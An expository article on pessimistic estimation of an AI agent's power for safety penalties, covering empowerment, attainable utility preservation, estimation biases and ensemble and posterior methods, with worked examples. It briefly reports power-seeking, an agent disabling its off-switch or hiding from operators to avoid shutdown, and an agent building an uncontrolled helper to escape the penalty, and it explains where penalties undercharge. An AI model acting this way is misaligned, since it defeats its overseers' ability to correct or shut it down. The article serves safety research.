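# Pessimistic and uncertainty-aware estimation of an AI agent's power

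## What an agent's power is, how it is penalised and where uncertainty enters

Pessimistic estimation of power is a proposed safety technique for artificial agents, chiefly those that learn by reinforcement, which means trying actions and collecting a numerical reward. Designers who worry that such an agent will acquire too much influence can subtract from its reward a penalty that grows with the power it gains. Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whatever the agent's current goal. This ability cannot be measured directly, so it must be estimated, and the estimate may be wrong. A pessimistic estimate is deliberately set high wherever the evidence is thin, so that an action whose effect on the agent's power is unknown is penalised roughly as much as one known to increase it greatly.

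The worry about power has a formal but disputed basis. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in environments with certain symmetries, including many in which someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the usefulness of power for many goals does not show that agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of catastrophe. For example, nearly everyone finds money useful, but few people rob banks to get it. His objection affects how much a power penalty is needed, but a designer who thinks the danger is small may still want one as a precaution.

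Penalising large changes in what an agent can do also discourages some more mundane accidents. Designers often specify rewards badly, and a factory robot with a faulty reward may break expensive equipment before anyone corrects it.

### Two families of measures

The older family comes from information theory. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, introduced empowerment in 2005. They treat an agent's actions as a message that it sends through the world, and its later sensor readings as the message that arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information (in bits) that the actions can carry into the later observations:

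E = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) p(o | a) log₂( p(o | a) / p(o) )

The sum runs over all actions a and observations o. Here p(o | a) is the probability of observation o after action a, p(o) is the overall probability of o, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions over the actions. If an agent has a hundred actions that all produce the same observation, the formula gives zero bits. When each action has a certain outcome, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. On an open grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put has log₂ 5 bits (about 2.32) over one step and log₂ 13 bits (about 3.70) over two.

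One of their examples shows that empowerment includes only the control that is visible in the agent's own observations, which matters to anyone who plans to penalise it. Over five steps on the empty grid, the agent has 5.93 bits of empowerment. With a pushable box nearby, it has up to 7.79 bits, because it can now control where the box ends up as well as where it stands itself. If the agent's sensor can't detect the box, its empowerment is 5.93 bits again, although it can push the box exactly as before.

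The second family starts from goals. For any goal, expressed as a reward function R, the agent's attainable utility is the value it could obtain if it pursued that goal from now on. Turner, Smith and colleagues average this over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of ( V\*(s) − R(s) )

V\*(s) is the attainable utility for R from state s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to future reward. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects its current state's reward whatever it does next, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random draw between 0 and 1. At a dead end, the agent's power is 1/2, the expected value of one draw. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in either, its power is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

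The goal-based measure is easier to interpret than empowerment. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026), who want AI systems to raise the power of humans, criticise empowerment for having no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. But averaging over goals requires choosing which goals to count and how much weight to give each. Turner and colleagues point out that if the distribution puts all its weight on the goal of staying at the dead end, the dead end becomes the state with the most power.

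An agent can have power it does not use. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish potential empowerment, which covers everything the agent could do, from actual empowerment, which covers only what its preferences leave open. For example, a footballer with the ball in front of an open goal could kick it anywhere but will shoot. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures empowerment using the actions that the model's own policy produces, without maximising over alternatives. This suits a test of how strongly a model steers events, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty, because an agent that always makes the same move scores zero however many other moves it has.

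### The attainable utility penalty

Penalties of this kind share a skeleton, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write as the designer's reward minus λ times a deviation from some baseline. The penalty weight λ sets how much reward one unit of deviation costs. The best-known version that bears on power is attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random and need have nothing to do with the task. For each of them the agent compares the attainable utility after an action a with the attainable utility after doing nothing, written ∅:

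PENALTY(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Penalised reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Qᵢ is the attainable utility for the i-th auxiliary goal, and both sums run over all the auxiliary goals. Dividing by SCALE makes the penalty a fraction of what the agent could already do, so the units of the auxiliary rewards cancel. The bars denote the absolute difference, so the penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, and a gain on one goal cannot cancel a loss on another. The formula penalises gains because an agent that hides from its operators to avoid shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not count this.

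In a made-up example, a delivery robot can take a short route, which earns a reward of 1 but requires it to pick up a key, or a long route, which earns 0.8 and changes nothing else. Its two auxiliary goals have values of 4 and 6 if it does nothing, so SCALE is 10, and λ is 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments. If the key opens a single cupboard, the values become 5 and 6. PENALTY is then 1, so 0.067 is deducted from the short route's reward, leaving 0.933. If it is a master key, the values become 10 and 10. PENALTY is then 10, so 0.67 is deducted, leaving 0.33. The robot should therefore take the short route if the key opens only the cupboard, and the long route if it is a master key, because 0.8 is less than 0.933 but more than 0.33.

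The inaction baseline is the power the agent would have had if it had done nothing, but "doing nothing" can mean several things. Lindner and colleagues use the term for a world in which the agent has been idle from the start. With that baseline, a robot that earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may afterwards put the vase back to match the baseline world, where the vase broke. Turner and colleagues therefore compare acting with not acting afresh at each step, as the formula above does.

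### What can be uncertain

Only some uncertainty calls for a margin. More data could remove epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, but not uncertainty that comes from chance in the world itself.

Wilson and colleagues use a small maze in which an agent's empowerment depends on what it knows. Cheese is at one end and an electric shock at the other, assigned at random with even odds, and a cue elsewhere in the maze reveals which is where. The agent can go left, go right or visit the cue. If it goes left or right, it is trapped there and its observation never changes again. Before the agent visits the cue, left and right look the same to it, since each is equally likely to lead to cheese or shock. It therefore has in effect two distinguishable actions and an empowerment of 1 bit. After the visit, all three actions lead to different observations, and its empowerment rises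 to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. An observer who already knew where the cheese was would have calculated 1.585 bits from the start.

If a coin toss decided between cheese and shock only after the agent had chosen, no cue could help, and 1 bit would be the right answer for everybody. The calculation gives 1 bit in both mazes, but only in the original does it leave out control that the agent could gain. A pessimistic estimate should therefore add a margin in the original maze but not in the coin-toss maze.

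Wilson and colleagues call empowerment "objective" when it is computed from the true probabilities and "subjective" when it is computed from the agent's beliefs about them. Researchers usually know the true probabilities only in small simulations, so a practical penalty has to use beliefs. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, divide the problem of measuring impact into a baseline, a measure and a world model, which helps to locate possible errors.

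The agent's world model predicts the result of each action. In the delivery example, it predicts whether the key opens one cupboard or every door in the building, but this is only a guess if the robot has never tried the key.

Learned values are a separate source of error. Agents usually learn attainable utilities from experience, and Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proved that the learned penalty converges to the correct one, given unlimited exploration and a suitable schedule of learning rates. Until it converges, errors in the auxiliary values can add up. The proof bounds the error in PENALTY by the sum of these errors, counting each value once for the action and once for doing nothing. If every value may be off by δ, then with their default of 30 auxiliary goals the penalty may be off by as much as 60δ.

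The baseline is also a prediction, of what would happen if the agent did nothing, and it enters the formula twice. Suppose the robot correctly values the master key at 10 and 10 but wrongly believes that doing nothing would leave it with 8 and 8. PENALTY shrinks from 10 to 4 while SCALE grows from 10 to 16. The amount subtracted from the robot's reward falls from 0.67 to about 0.17, which leaves 0.83 for the short route, so the robot takes the master key.

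Some mistakes about power come from how the designer defines the penalty, and neither more data nor a margin for epistemic uncertainty corrects them. In one of the 2019 test cases, the operators will shut the agent down unless it disables the off-switch within its first two steps. If the agent compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, the difference is only 1, because it could still disable the switch after waiting. Comparing disabling the switch with actual shutdown gives 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the γ of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. The gap comes from the designer's choice of comparison. Naiff and Goel describe a similar mistake, in which an agent builds a second agent outside its control and the penalty leaves out the second agent's power because it tracks only the first agent's abilities.

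### Why the direction of error matters

Empowerment was first proposed as something for agents to pursue. Klyubin and colleagues summarised it as "keep your options open", and researchers have continued to build agents that receive a bonus for it. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), the pursuit of highly empowered states often takes the form of power-seeking. If an agent rewarded in this way underestimates the power it could gain, it misses an opportunity, such as entering a useful room, and the agent itself bears most of the loss.

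A penalty reverses this. When the estimate is too low, the agent can make a dangerous gain in power for too small a penalty. If the delivery robot mistakes the master key for a cupboard key, it is penalised 0.067 instead of 0.67 and gains access to the whole building. If it mistakes the cupboard key for the master key, it takes the long route and the designers lose 0.2 of task reward. The two estimation errors are the same size, but their consequences are very different. That difference is the basic case for erring high, and it assumes that there is something worth protecting. In a building with nothing worth guarding, erring high loses 0.2 of task reward on every delivery without making anyone safer.

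The direction of ordinary errors also matters, because estimates that average over what the agent does not know tend to be too low, as the 1-bit estimate in the maze was.

"Pessimistic" can have two opposite meanings here. In reinforcement learning, it normally describes a low estimate of what the agent will achieve. For example, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that scores each plan by its lowest value across the world models the agent still considers plausible. A pessimistic estimate of power is a high estimate of what the agent could achieve, because a more powerful agent is worse for the people trying to contain it. A power penalty calculated from standard pessimistic values could therefore be too small.

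Raising every value does not work either, because the penalty measures a change. A high estimate of a gain needs a high value for acting and a low value for doing nothing. The robot with a baseline estimate of 8 and 8 overestimated its abilities in the baseline, which lowered its penalty.

Searches of the preprint literature have found no published experiment on a pessimistic power penalty itself, so most of the evidence on the proposal comes from work on its components and on closely related methods. The planning agents in the 2019 tests had perfect models of their small worlds, which left no uncertainty about the dynamics to penalise. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to larger environments, using a single random auxiliary goal. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024),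 agents lose reward for the power that other agents hold over them, measured by assuming that those others turn hostile. This penalty considers the worst a teammate might do, whereas a pessimistic power penalty would consider the worst case given the agent's uncertainty about its own power.

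## Why ordinary estimates tend to undercharge uncertain power

A penalty can only account for the power that its estimate includes. The usual estimates are too low when the designer averages over several candidate world models, when a neural network estimates a lower bound on empowerment, and when the agent chooses among many actions whose power estimates contain random error. These problems have separate causes, so one system can have all three.

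### Averaging over models hides power

Suppose an action would give an agent access to a panel with two buttons and two lamps. Each button lights a different lamp, but nobody knows which button lights which. Under either wiring, the agent's choice of button determines which lamp comes on, so its empowerment over one press is 1 bit. If the designer averages the two wirings with equal weight, each button in the averaged model lights the left lamp half the time. The lamp then carries no information about the button, and the estimated empowerment is 0 bits. If the evidence favours one wiring by 90 to 10, the averaged model behaves like a panel that lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, and the estimate is about 0.53 bits, still below the 1 bit that the real panel gives the agent.

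The same thing happens with any set of models. Mutual information, written I(A;O), is the quantity that empowerment maximises: the number of bits that the observation O reveals about the action A when the agent picks its actions at random in some fixed way. Let W stand for the true world model, which has no influence on the random choice of action. Someone who sees both O and W learns at least as much about the action as someone who sees only O:

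I(A;O) ≤ I(A;O,W) = I(A;O | W)

The left side is the mutual information in the averaged model, and the right side is the average of the mutual informations in the separate models. The inequality holds because mutual information is convex in the channel when the action probabilities are fixed. Choosing the best action probabilities separately for each model can only raise the right side, so the capacity of the averaged model is at most the average of the capacities.

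*Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) calls this calculation "context-free" empowerment. The calculation averages the channel over the possible world states, so it ignores that an action may have different effects in different states.

Attainable utility has the same problem. Let the goal be to light the left lamp as often as possible in ten presses:

| Estimate | Wirings equally likely | One wiring 90% likely |
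|---|---|---|
| Averaged model treated as the world | 5 | 9 |
| Agent learns from its first press | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Agent knows the wiring from the start | 10 | 10 |

The averaged model treats the wiring as a fresh coin toss at every press, so the agent cannot learn from earlier results and averages 5 successes in ten presses. In reality the wiring stays the same. The first press succeeds half the time and reveals the wiring, so the other nine all succeed, for an average of 9.5. The difference of 4.5 is the value of information, which is what the agent gains by seeing a result and acting on it. Knowing the wiring in advance would add only another 0.5.

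Some definitions of empowerment leave out this kind of learning even when the model keeps the wiring constant. In the original multi-step definition, the agent chooses all its actions in advance and only the final state counts. With equally likely wirings, that gives 0 bits for ten presses, because the last lamp alone does not reveal which button the agent pressed. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) likewise computes empowerment from an agent's beliefs without conditioning on what the agent observes along the way. By contrast, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) lets each action depend on everything observed so far and counts the whole sequence of states. On the panel, that measure gives 9 bits out of a possible 10.

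A penalty omitted at first may not be applied later, when the agent learns the wiring and its estimated power rises. If the agent learns the wiring by pressing a button itself, a penalty that tracks its beliefs could apply to that press, just as it could apply to the visit to the cue in the maze of Wilson and colleagues. But if a technician presses a button while the agent watches, the agent learns the wiring whether it acts or not. Its estimated power rises equally in the inaction baseline, so the difference is zero and the agent is never penalized for the panel.

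### Ignorance counted as noise

Many real quantities, such as the position of a robot arm, vary continuously. For a single channel of this kind with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, the capacity is

½ log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

If the agent's actions have a signal power of 15 and the noise power is 1, the capacity is ½ log₂ 16, or 2 bits. Suppose the arm also has a constant offset that the agent has not yet measured, and the model's uncertainty about it has a variance of 4. If the designer adds this variance to the noise, the noise power rises to 5 and the capacity falls to ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit. But the agent could measure the offset and subtract it, which would restore the capacity to 2 bits.

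In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) made this type of calculation with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts an outcome together with a variance, which is larger where data is scarce. They used the whole predictive distribution as the channel from actions to outcomes, so ignorance about the dynamics acts as noise and lowers the estimate. To predict several steps ahead, however, they carried forward only the mean of each prediction. This shortcut tends to raise the estimate because, as they acknowledge, it tends to understate the variance. They considered the error negligible over the short horizons they used.

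Jung and colleagues added a separate bonus that moves the empowerment score towards its maximum as the prediction becomes less certain. Their agent sought empowerment, so the bonus encouraged it to explore. Without a correction, a penalty that uses the same channel would be smallest where the agent has the least experience.

The ordinary noise level is also partly the designer's choice. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds sensor noise because the capacity formula gives infinity when the noise is zero. Jung and colleagues found that too little noise puts empowerment near its maximum everywhere, while too much hides the differences between actions. They set the level for each task by trial and error. A poor choice can therefore make a power penalty too small even when the agent's model of the dynamics is perfect.

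### Estimators that approach empowerment from below

In small worlds, researchers can compute empowerment with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions with the most distinctive results. The cost grows exponentially with the number of steps. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with a lower bound that neural networks can learn. It starts from another way of writing mutual information, for a given starting state:

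I(A;S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the agent's action before anyone sees the result S′, and H(A | S′) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The second term depends on the true probability of each action given the result, which is usually unknown. The method therefore trains a decoder, q(a | s′), to guess the action from the result. On average, no decoder can assign a higher log-probability to the real action than one that uses the true probabilities. It follows that

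I(A;S′) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(a | s′)

*Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017) shows that the gap is exactly the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the actions and the decoder's guesses. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the gap is zero only when the decoder is perfect.

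Suppose the two-button panel's wiring is fixed and the agent presses each button half the time, so the true value is 1 bit. A decoder that gives the correct button a probability of 0.9 produces an estimate of 1 + log₂ 0.9, or about 0.85 bits. At a probability of 0.75, the estimate is about 0.58 bits, and an untrained decoder that guesses evenly produces 0. Decoders learn from past interactions, so the estimate is likely to be furthest below the true value in situations the agent has rarely met.

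Poorly chosen action probabilities also lower the estimate. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the mutual information under any policy is at most the empowerment. Jung and colleagues give the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses evenly among them, the mutual information is about 0.08 bits. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it could choose the last action half the time. If the last action turned a master key, a penalty based on choosing evenly would miss more than nine tenths of the control the key provides.

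If a lower bound puts a state's empowerment at 3 bits, an agent that seeks power will find at least that much there, but a penalty based on the same bound may be too small, because the true value could be 10 bits. Subtracting a baseline does not help if the decoder is more accurate for the baseline than for the new state. Suppose that doing nothing leaves the agent with 3 bits of empowerment, which the decoder estimates at 2.9, while an unfamiliar action leads to 6 bits, which it estimates at 3.5. The agent is then penalized for a gain of 0.6 bits when the real gain is 3.

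How much this matters depends on how close the bound is to the true value. Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates with exact values in static environments with at most 400 states, using small images, five actions and a horizon of five steps. In an environment of two connected rooms, the correlation was 1.00 and R², which measures how much of the variation the estimates explain, was 0.90. An ordinary R² would equal the square of the correlation, so this one was presumably calculated by comparing the estimates directly with the exact values. If so, the estimates ranked the positions almost perfectly but were consistently off in level or scale.

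Mohamed and Rezende point out that an empowerment-seeking agent needs only to find where empowerment is highest. A penalty also depends on how large the differences in empowerment are. A constant shortfall in the estimate would cancel when the designer subtracts the baseline, and a larger penalty weight could correct a constant scale error, but neither remedy works when the shortfall varies from state to state.

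Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, found a case where it did vary. They applied Mohamed and Rezende's method to images of a pendulum, whose empowerment is highest when it stands upright. The method failed to give the upright position a high value, so a penalty based on it would have undercharged the agent where it had the most control. Zhao and colleagues were promoting a rival estimator, but they also report that Karl and colleagues' lower bound came close to the analytical solution when it had direct readings of the pendulum's state. Their own method fits a Gaussian channel and computes its capacity directly, which avoids the decoder's gap. But it still relies on one learned model, and it can overestimate or underestimate empowerment.

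Even with a good decoder, the estimate depends on how well the agent has learned to use its body. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) describes how training can stall when an agent learns distinct skills by maximising the usual bound. At first most skills end in nearly the same place, so the decoder cannot tell them apart, the reward does little to separate them, and both the skills and the decoder barely change. With a different lower bound and several levels of planning, a simulated four-legged robot learned to reach goals across an area of 800 by 800 units, compared with 30 by 30 and 4 by 4 for earlier methods. The comparison is uneven because the new agent worked over much longer periods, with some goals taking more than 13 minutes of movement. But the older methods also failed in a smaller test arena where the new bound succeeded. A low estimate may therefore mean that training has not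 yet found what the agent could do.

### How tight the upper bounds are

None of these neural methods gives an upper bound. The simplest one comes from counting action sequences. An agent with N possible sequences can send at most log₂ N bits, however the world responds. Jung and colleagues' bonus moves uncertain scores towards this maximum. On the two-button panel, the bound is 1 bit, which equals the true value.

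The bound is often much looser. One of Jung and colleagues' examples is a taxi on a five-by-five grid that can move, pick up a passenger or drop one off. Its six actions allow 216 three-step sequences, so the upper bound is about 7.8 bits. In the states they plotted, the true values ran from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. The gap tends to widen with longer horizons because the number of sequences multiplies at every step, while many of them end in the same state.

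Counting outcomes can be more accurate than counting action sequences. On the open grid described earlier, an agent has 3,125 sequences of five actions, or 11.6 bits, but it can reach only 61 squares, so the exact figure is 5.93 bits. This count depends on knowing which squares the agent can reach, so if the model leaves out a door, the count will also leave out the squares behind it.

A tighter bound compares the results of each action with any reference distribution r(o) over observations:

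capacity ≤ max over a of KL( p(o | a) ‖ r(o) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the two sides are equal with the best choice of r. If the agent knows the panel's wiring, an even reference distribution gives 1 bit, the correct value. A reference distribution of 90 to 10 gives 3.3 bits, which is worse than counting the buttons. The formula also needs the true p(o | a), which is a more serious difficulty. If the designer inserts the averaged model of the panel, the result is 0 bits, which bounds the empowerment of that model but not of the real panel.

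### Choosing among noisy estimates

An estimator that is right on average can still undercharge the actions that the agent chooses. Suppose that 100 actions would each increase the agent's power by 5 units, and that each estimate has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 2. If all the actions earn the same task reward, the agent will choose the one with the lowest estimated gain, because it carries the smallest penalty. The lowest of 100 estimates is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, which is about 0 here, so the agent gains 5 units of power with almost no penalty.

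Adding two standard deviations to every estimate raises the lowest one only to about 4. Each estimate then has a 98% chance of being at least as high as the true value, but the chance that all 100 are high enough is only about 10%. To raise that chance to 95%, the designer would have to add about 3.3 standard deviations, or 6.6 units. The agent would then be penalized for about 11.6 units of power on a typical action that gains it 5. The problem also grows with the number of actions. Without a margin, the lowest estimate is about 1.9 among 10 actions and −1.5 among 1,000.

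A margin can improve the agent's choice without fully correcting the estimate. Suppose the agent also has a safe action that earns the same reward and is known to increase its power by only 1 unit. Without a margin, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 uncertain actions has an estimate below 1. Adding two standard deviations to each uncertain estimate reduces that chance to about 0.3%, although the lowest adjusted estimate is still typically below the true value of 5.

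The example assumes independent errors and equal rewards. If a single faulty model makes all the estimates too low by the same amount, the agent has no unusually low estimate to pick out, but the penalty is still too low whichever action it takes. Large differences in task reward also weaken the effect, because the agent no longer chooses by the penalty alone.

Jung and colleagues found a mild version of this problem in an agent that sought empowerment. The agent tried to balance a simulated bicycle by estimating each action's score from 200 random samples and choosing the action with the highest score. It recovered when the upright bicycle began to tip to one side but fell when the bicycle began to tip equally fast to the other. With more samples it recovered in both cases, so random error in the scores was enough to change the outcome.

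### When estimates come out too high

Some ordinary errors increase the estimate. Attainable utility is the value of the best available option, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If two options are each worth 5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the higher estimate averages about 6.1. With ten such options, the highest averages about 8.1. This bias can increase the charge for an action that opens up many options, but it can also increase the baseline, which reduces the charge.

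Averaging a model one step at a time can also make an agent appear to have power it lacks. Suppose an agent must pass through two doors to reach a vault, and it can open exactly one of them but does not know which. It can't reach the vault in either case. But if the model gives each door an independent 50% chance of opening, the agent appears to have a 25% chance of reaching the vault. The convexity result does not rule out this error, because it applies only when the designer averages the complete channel from action sequences to final observations.

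Small samples can exaggerate empowerment too. Suppose the lamps on the panel come on at random, so the agent has no control over them, and it tries each button once. Half the time the two presses light different lamps. A designer who takes these results at face value will estimate the agent's empowerment at 1 bit. A designer who starts from an even spread of possible probabilities for each button, and averages over what remains possible after the two presses, will get about 0.08 bits. The second estimate is much closer to the truth if the lamps are random. But if the wiring is fixed, the agent has the full 1 bit, and the second estimate is too low by more than nine tenths of a bit.

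## Four ways to compute a pessimistic estimate of power

A pessimistic estimate avoids the loss from averaging by treating each candidate model separately. The designer calculates the agent's power gain in each model by comparing acting with doing nothing in that same model, then combines the results into one penalty. For the two-button panel, this gives 1 bit instead of 0.

When the candidate models disagree about how much an action would increase the agent's power, whether the agent acts can depend on how their estimates are combined. Suppose an action earns a task reward of 5, doing nothing earns 0, and the penalty weight λ is 1. Three world models are consistent with the evidence. The action raises the agent's power by 1 in the first model (probability 0.70), by 2 in the second (0.25), and by 20 in the third (0.05).

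| Rule for the charge | Charge | Reward after the charge | Does the agent act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.2 | 2.8 | Yes |
| 95% quantile | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 10.4 | −5.4 | No |
| Average of the worst tenth | 11 | −6 | No |
| Maximum | 20 | −15 | No |

The 95% quantile is the smallest number such that the gain has at least a 95% chance of being at or below it. The worst tenth is the 10% of probability with the highest gains, half of it from the third model and half from the second. The mean is higher here than the 95% quantile, even though it is not a pessimistic rule.

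### Confidence bounds

The cheapest method adds a margin to a single estimate. If the agent has tried an action many times, the margin can depend on the number of tries. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, covers any quantity that lies between 0 and some maximum B. After n independent observations, the true average has a probability of at least 1 − δ of being no higher than

observed average + B × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

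The designer supplies the number of tries n, the maximum power gain B and the tolerated error rate δ. For example, an action might lead either to a corridor, where the agent gains no power, or to a control room, where it gains 20. So far it has always led to the corridor. With δ at 0.05, the penalty is 7.7 after 10 tries and 2.4 after 100. For an action the agent has never tried, the formula gives no finite bound, so the penalty is the maximum of 20. A task reward of 5 first exceeds the penalty after 24 tries. If the bounds for 1,000 different actions must all hold, the designer can divide δ by 1,000, and the reward then first exceeds the penalty after 80 tries.

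The computing cost is negligible, but counting works only if the agent returns to the same situation. In a continuous world it almost never does, so designers use a statistical model that predicts a variance as well as a mean, such as the Gaussian processes of Jung and colleagues. The charge becomes

mean + k × standard deviation

The multiplier k sets the degree of pessimism. When k is 2 and the error is normally distributed, there is about a 2% chance that the true gain exceeds the charge, but for other distributions the chance can be as high as 20%. In the three-model example it is 5%, because the third model's gain of 20 exceeds the charge of 10.4. Raising the charge to 20 would take a k of about 4.3, and any k below about 0.68 lets the agent act.

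Counts also measure familiarity with a single step, while power depends on everything that could follow. A robot that has opened a door 1,000 times can predict that the door will open and still know nothing about the machines behind it. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, call uncertainty about the next step "myopic", as distinct from uncertainty about long-run value. A penalty for power therefore needs a margin that covers long-run uncertainty as well as the next step.

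### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several world models that the designer trains separately on the same task, with different random starting weights or different samples of the data. The designer calculates the power gain in each member and penalizes the agent for either the mean gain plus k standard deviations or the highest gain. The tuning parameters are k and the number of members. The computation needed for both training and calculating power grows in proportion to the number of members.

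The members' predictions contain chance as well as disagreement, and Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, give the formula that separates them. For a single number, such as the position of a robot arm, member m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance Σₘ, and the ensemble as a whole has

total variance = average of Σₘ + average of (μₘ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the members' means. The average of Σₘ measures chance in the world itself. The other term measures disagreement between the members, a sign of epistemic uncertainty, and sets the margin.

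Sharma and Precup then merge the ensemble into one bell-shaped prediction with the total variance. This suits their purpose of planning, but it would undo the benefit for a power penalty. For the robot arm with the unmeasured offset, using each member separately would give 2 bits of empowerment, but the merged prediction gives only 1 bit.

Disagreement between world models about the next state is also a poor substitute for disagreement about power. *Bounded Exploration with World Model Uncertainty in Soft Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024) describes an agent that explores where five world models disagree, and measures disagreement by summing the variance of their predictions over all dimensions of the state. A penalty based on that sum could be large where the models disagree about how some papers will scatter and small where they disagree only about whether a lock is open,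 even though the lock could matter more to the agent's power. Calculating power under each model first, and then measuring how much the results vary, avoids this problem.

An ensemble misses any possibility that none of its members represents. Suppose an ensemble has five members, each drawn independently from the three models in the example. There is a 77% chance that none of them is the third model, in which case the charge is at most 2.6 under either rule (with k at 2) and the agent acts. If the members' gains are instead 1, 1, 1, 2 and 20, the charge is about 20 under both rules and the agent does not act. The same evidence can therefore lead to opposite decisions, depending on luck in training. The designer would need 59 members for a 95% chance of including the third model. Real ensembles may do worse, because networks with the same design and data can share a mistake.

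### One pair of networks for many goals

Attainable utility adds to the expense because it needs a value for every auxiliary goal. Five value networks for each of 30 goals would make 150 networks. A universal value network takes a description of the policy as an extra input, so one network can serve all the goals, but an ensemble still needs several copies of it. Zanger and colleagues replace the whole ensemble with a single pair of networks, in four steps:

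1. Create a network g with random weights and never train it. For each state s, action a and policy description z, it outputs an arbitrary number g(s, a, z).
2. For each recorded step from s to s′, calculate an artificial reward, r = g(s, a, z) − γ g(s′, a′, z), where a′ is the action that policy z would take next.
3. Train a second network, u, to predict the discounted total of these artificial rewards under policy z.
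4. Use the squared error (u − g)² as the measure of uncertainty.

In the discounted sum of artificial rewards along a path, all the terms cancel except the first g, so the correct answer for u is g itself. If the records cover every place the policy would go, u can learn that answer and the error disappears. Otherwise the error persists, even at steps that the records do cover. Zanger and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states in which the records contain only action "a". If a policy switches to an untried action "b" in the third state, u is also wrong in the first two, because their values depend on what happens later, even though a visit count would show nothing unusual there.

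They proved that for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of universal value networks with independent random starts. They also tested the method with finite networks, in a grid world with four coloured doors. The recorded behaviour was expert except in certain situations, such as when the right door was on the north wall. The agent could reject some tasks in advance and then had to attempt one of the others, so it did best if it could recognise the tasks for which the records lacked expert behaviour. On the largest grid, the method's average return was 6.72, compared with 6.53 for an ensemble of 35 networks, 4.64 for an ensemble of three and 3.39 for rejecting tasks at random. The margins of error of the top two scores overlap. A common measure of novelty that looks only one step ahead scored 2.25, worse than random rejection, although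 a modified version reached 5.64.

The method estimates uncertainty for policies it is given but does not find those policies, a limitation that Zanger and colleagues acknowledge in general terms. This matters for a power penalty because attainable utility depends on the best policy. If nobody has supplied a policy that makes use of the control room, the method gives no warning about it. The scale of the method's error is also somewhat arbitrary. Where the records have no bearing on a situation, the error reflects how much random networks differ before training, which is unrelated to how much power might be available. The designer therefore has to choose a multiplier large enough to turn that error into a realistic penalty.

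### Posteriors over world models

A posterior gives the probability of each candidate model, which an ensemble only roughly approximates by weighting its members equally. The designer starts with prior probabilities, updates them with the data, draws many models from the posterior and calculates the power gain in each. The pessimistic estimate is either a high quantile of these gains or the average of the worst fraction α.

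This method requires one power calculation per draw, plus the computation needed to draw the models. In a small world, the designer can obtain a posterior by counting transitions. For large learned models, exact posteriors are generally infeasible to compute, as Zanger and colleagues point out, so designers have to approximate them, often with an ensemble.

A quantile limits how often the charge is too low, but not how far it falls short. In the example, the third model could give a gain of 2,000 instead of 20 and the 95% quantile would still be 2. But if the third model's probability rose from 0.05 to 0.051 and the second's fell by the same amount, the quantile would jump from 2 to 20. A designer who relies on the quantile to catch rare disasters therefore has to choose the percentage with those disasters in mind.

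The tail average, which financial analysts call expected shortfall, does respond to the size of a disaster. If the third model's gain were 2,000, the average of the worst tenth would be 1,001. With the original gains, and for any α between 0.05 and 0.30, the tail average is

2 + 0.9/α

At α = 0.30, the average over the worst 30% equals the task reward of 5, so the agent acts only if the designer sets α above 0.30. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary mean, and any α of 0.05 or less gives the maximum.

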